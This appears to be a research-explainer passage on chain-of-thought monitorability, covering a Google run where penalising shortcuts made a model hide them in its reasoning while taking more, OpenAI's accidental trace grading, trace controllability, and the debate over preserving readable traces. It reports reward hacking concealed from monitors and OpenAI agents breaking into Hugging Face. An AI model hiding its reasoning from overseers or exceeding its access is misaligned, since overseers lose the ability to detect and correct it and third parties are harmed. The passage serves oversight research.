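Google accidentally created this kind of pressure when a penalty for shortcuts reached the written reasoning. To estimate the effect, it analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the results in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The model failed to mention 11.2% of the shortcuts it took at the start of training and 36.4% by the end. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26%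 more common.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start. Shortcuts not mentioned in the trace would have risen from 112 to about 459, and those mentioned would have fallen from 888 to about 801. Someone who judged the run by its traces would have seen a slight improvement while the model was taking more shortcuts.

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them, but it comes from one small run. It also doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, which reinforcement learning can produce without the penalty.

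OpenAI also accidentally graded reasoning traces while training some of its models, and concluded that this probably had no substantial effect on how well people could monitor them. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely accepts this conclusion. The reviewer estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the accident raised about deploying the models. Any damage from such grading probably depends on how often and how strongly it affects the reward.

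### Better prediction and more control

Pachocki argued in September that monitoring was getting harder for reasons other than architecture. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which he co-wrote, examined the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by models. It measures two abilities that could make a trace less informative:

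- **Ability without written steps.** A model that can solve a problem silently doesn't need to put the reasoning in its trace.
- **Controllability.** This is how well a model can shape its trace on request, for example by solving a problem without using a certain word.

The first ability rises as a base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity}=p(x_1,\dots,x_T)^{-1/T}$$

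A model has a perplexity of 4 if it gives every token a probability of 1/4, and a perplexity of 2 if it gives every token a probability of 1/2. A likely reason for the link is that much pretraining text states a question and its answer with no working in between, so the model has to find the answer in a single pass to predict it well.

Developers can choose not to loop layers, but they can't avoid this effect without giving up on better base models, because the purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity. The December post by draganover also reports a strong correlation between perplexity and how well models perform without written steps. The correlation alone is weak evidence, because models improved in many other ways over the same period.

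OpenAI found that some architectural changes also improve silent reasoning. So Pachocki was right that the trend doesn't depend on architecture, but architecture can add to it, as the critics said.

Reinforcement learning and model-written training data can increase a model's control over its reasoning traces. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little control over their traces. Cheng later noted that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control than any current model. Nobody noticed this when it was released because the test did not exist yet.

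High scores on these measures show only that a model can leave something out of its trace. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

### Whether readable traces are worth preserving

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for protecting readable traces. Their co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They argue that models which reason in human language give people a unique opportunity to look for an intention to misbehave in the text. They accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, so they recommend using traces alongside other safety methods, and they ask developers to consider how their decisions affect the traces. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) points out that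 the 2025 paper, which Pachocki co-wrote, asked developers to report changes like the one attributed to Astra.

The strongest practical evidence for their position comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the agents' reasoning was one of the few ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened.

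Other researchers never expected traces to be a lasting safeguard. Dong reports that they see written reasoning as largely a by-product of current training. As developers change their methods, models may write out less of their reasoning, and monitoring will then need other tools.

Both sides agree that traces are fragile, a word Korbak and colleagues use in their paper's full title. Pachocki himself, in a statement quoted by Reece (2026) in *Astra*, calls monitoring them "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". The UK AI Security Institute has used its pre-release tests to track the properties that make it possible to monitor models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

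The practical disagreement is over how much performance to give up to preserve traces, a safeguard that may not last. Relying on traces alone would be a serious risk for a company, but the likely replacements cannot yet do everything traces do. Probes, for example, can show that a model has settled on an answer, but not necessarily why. Preserving traces for a few more years would give researchers time to improve the alternatives. A developer that gives up traces early for better performance puts pressure on its competitors to do the same.

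Outsiders could judge the decline more easily if developers published comparable measurements. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators: how natural the traces are, how faithful they are, how much misbehaviour a monitor detects, and how much the traces help the monitor. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them reports all four. Ward and colleagues suggest that companies also track the time horizon without written steps, which takes few resources to measure.

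Training may be able to reverse some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a trace for making the model's own output easier to predict. The method uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. It improved monitoring in all three tested models whose traces other training had deliberately made less informative, for example by compressing them. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose traces had not been degraded. However, as in the Hohokam example, a trace can predict an answer well and still give the wrong reasons for it.
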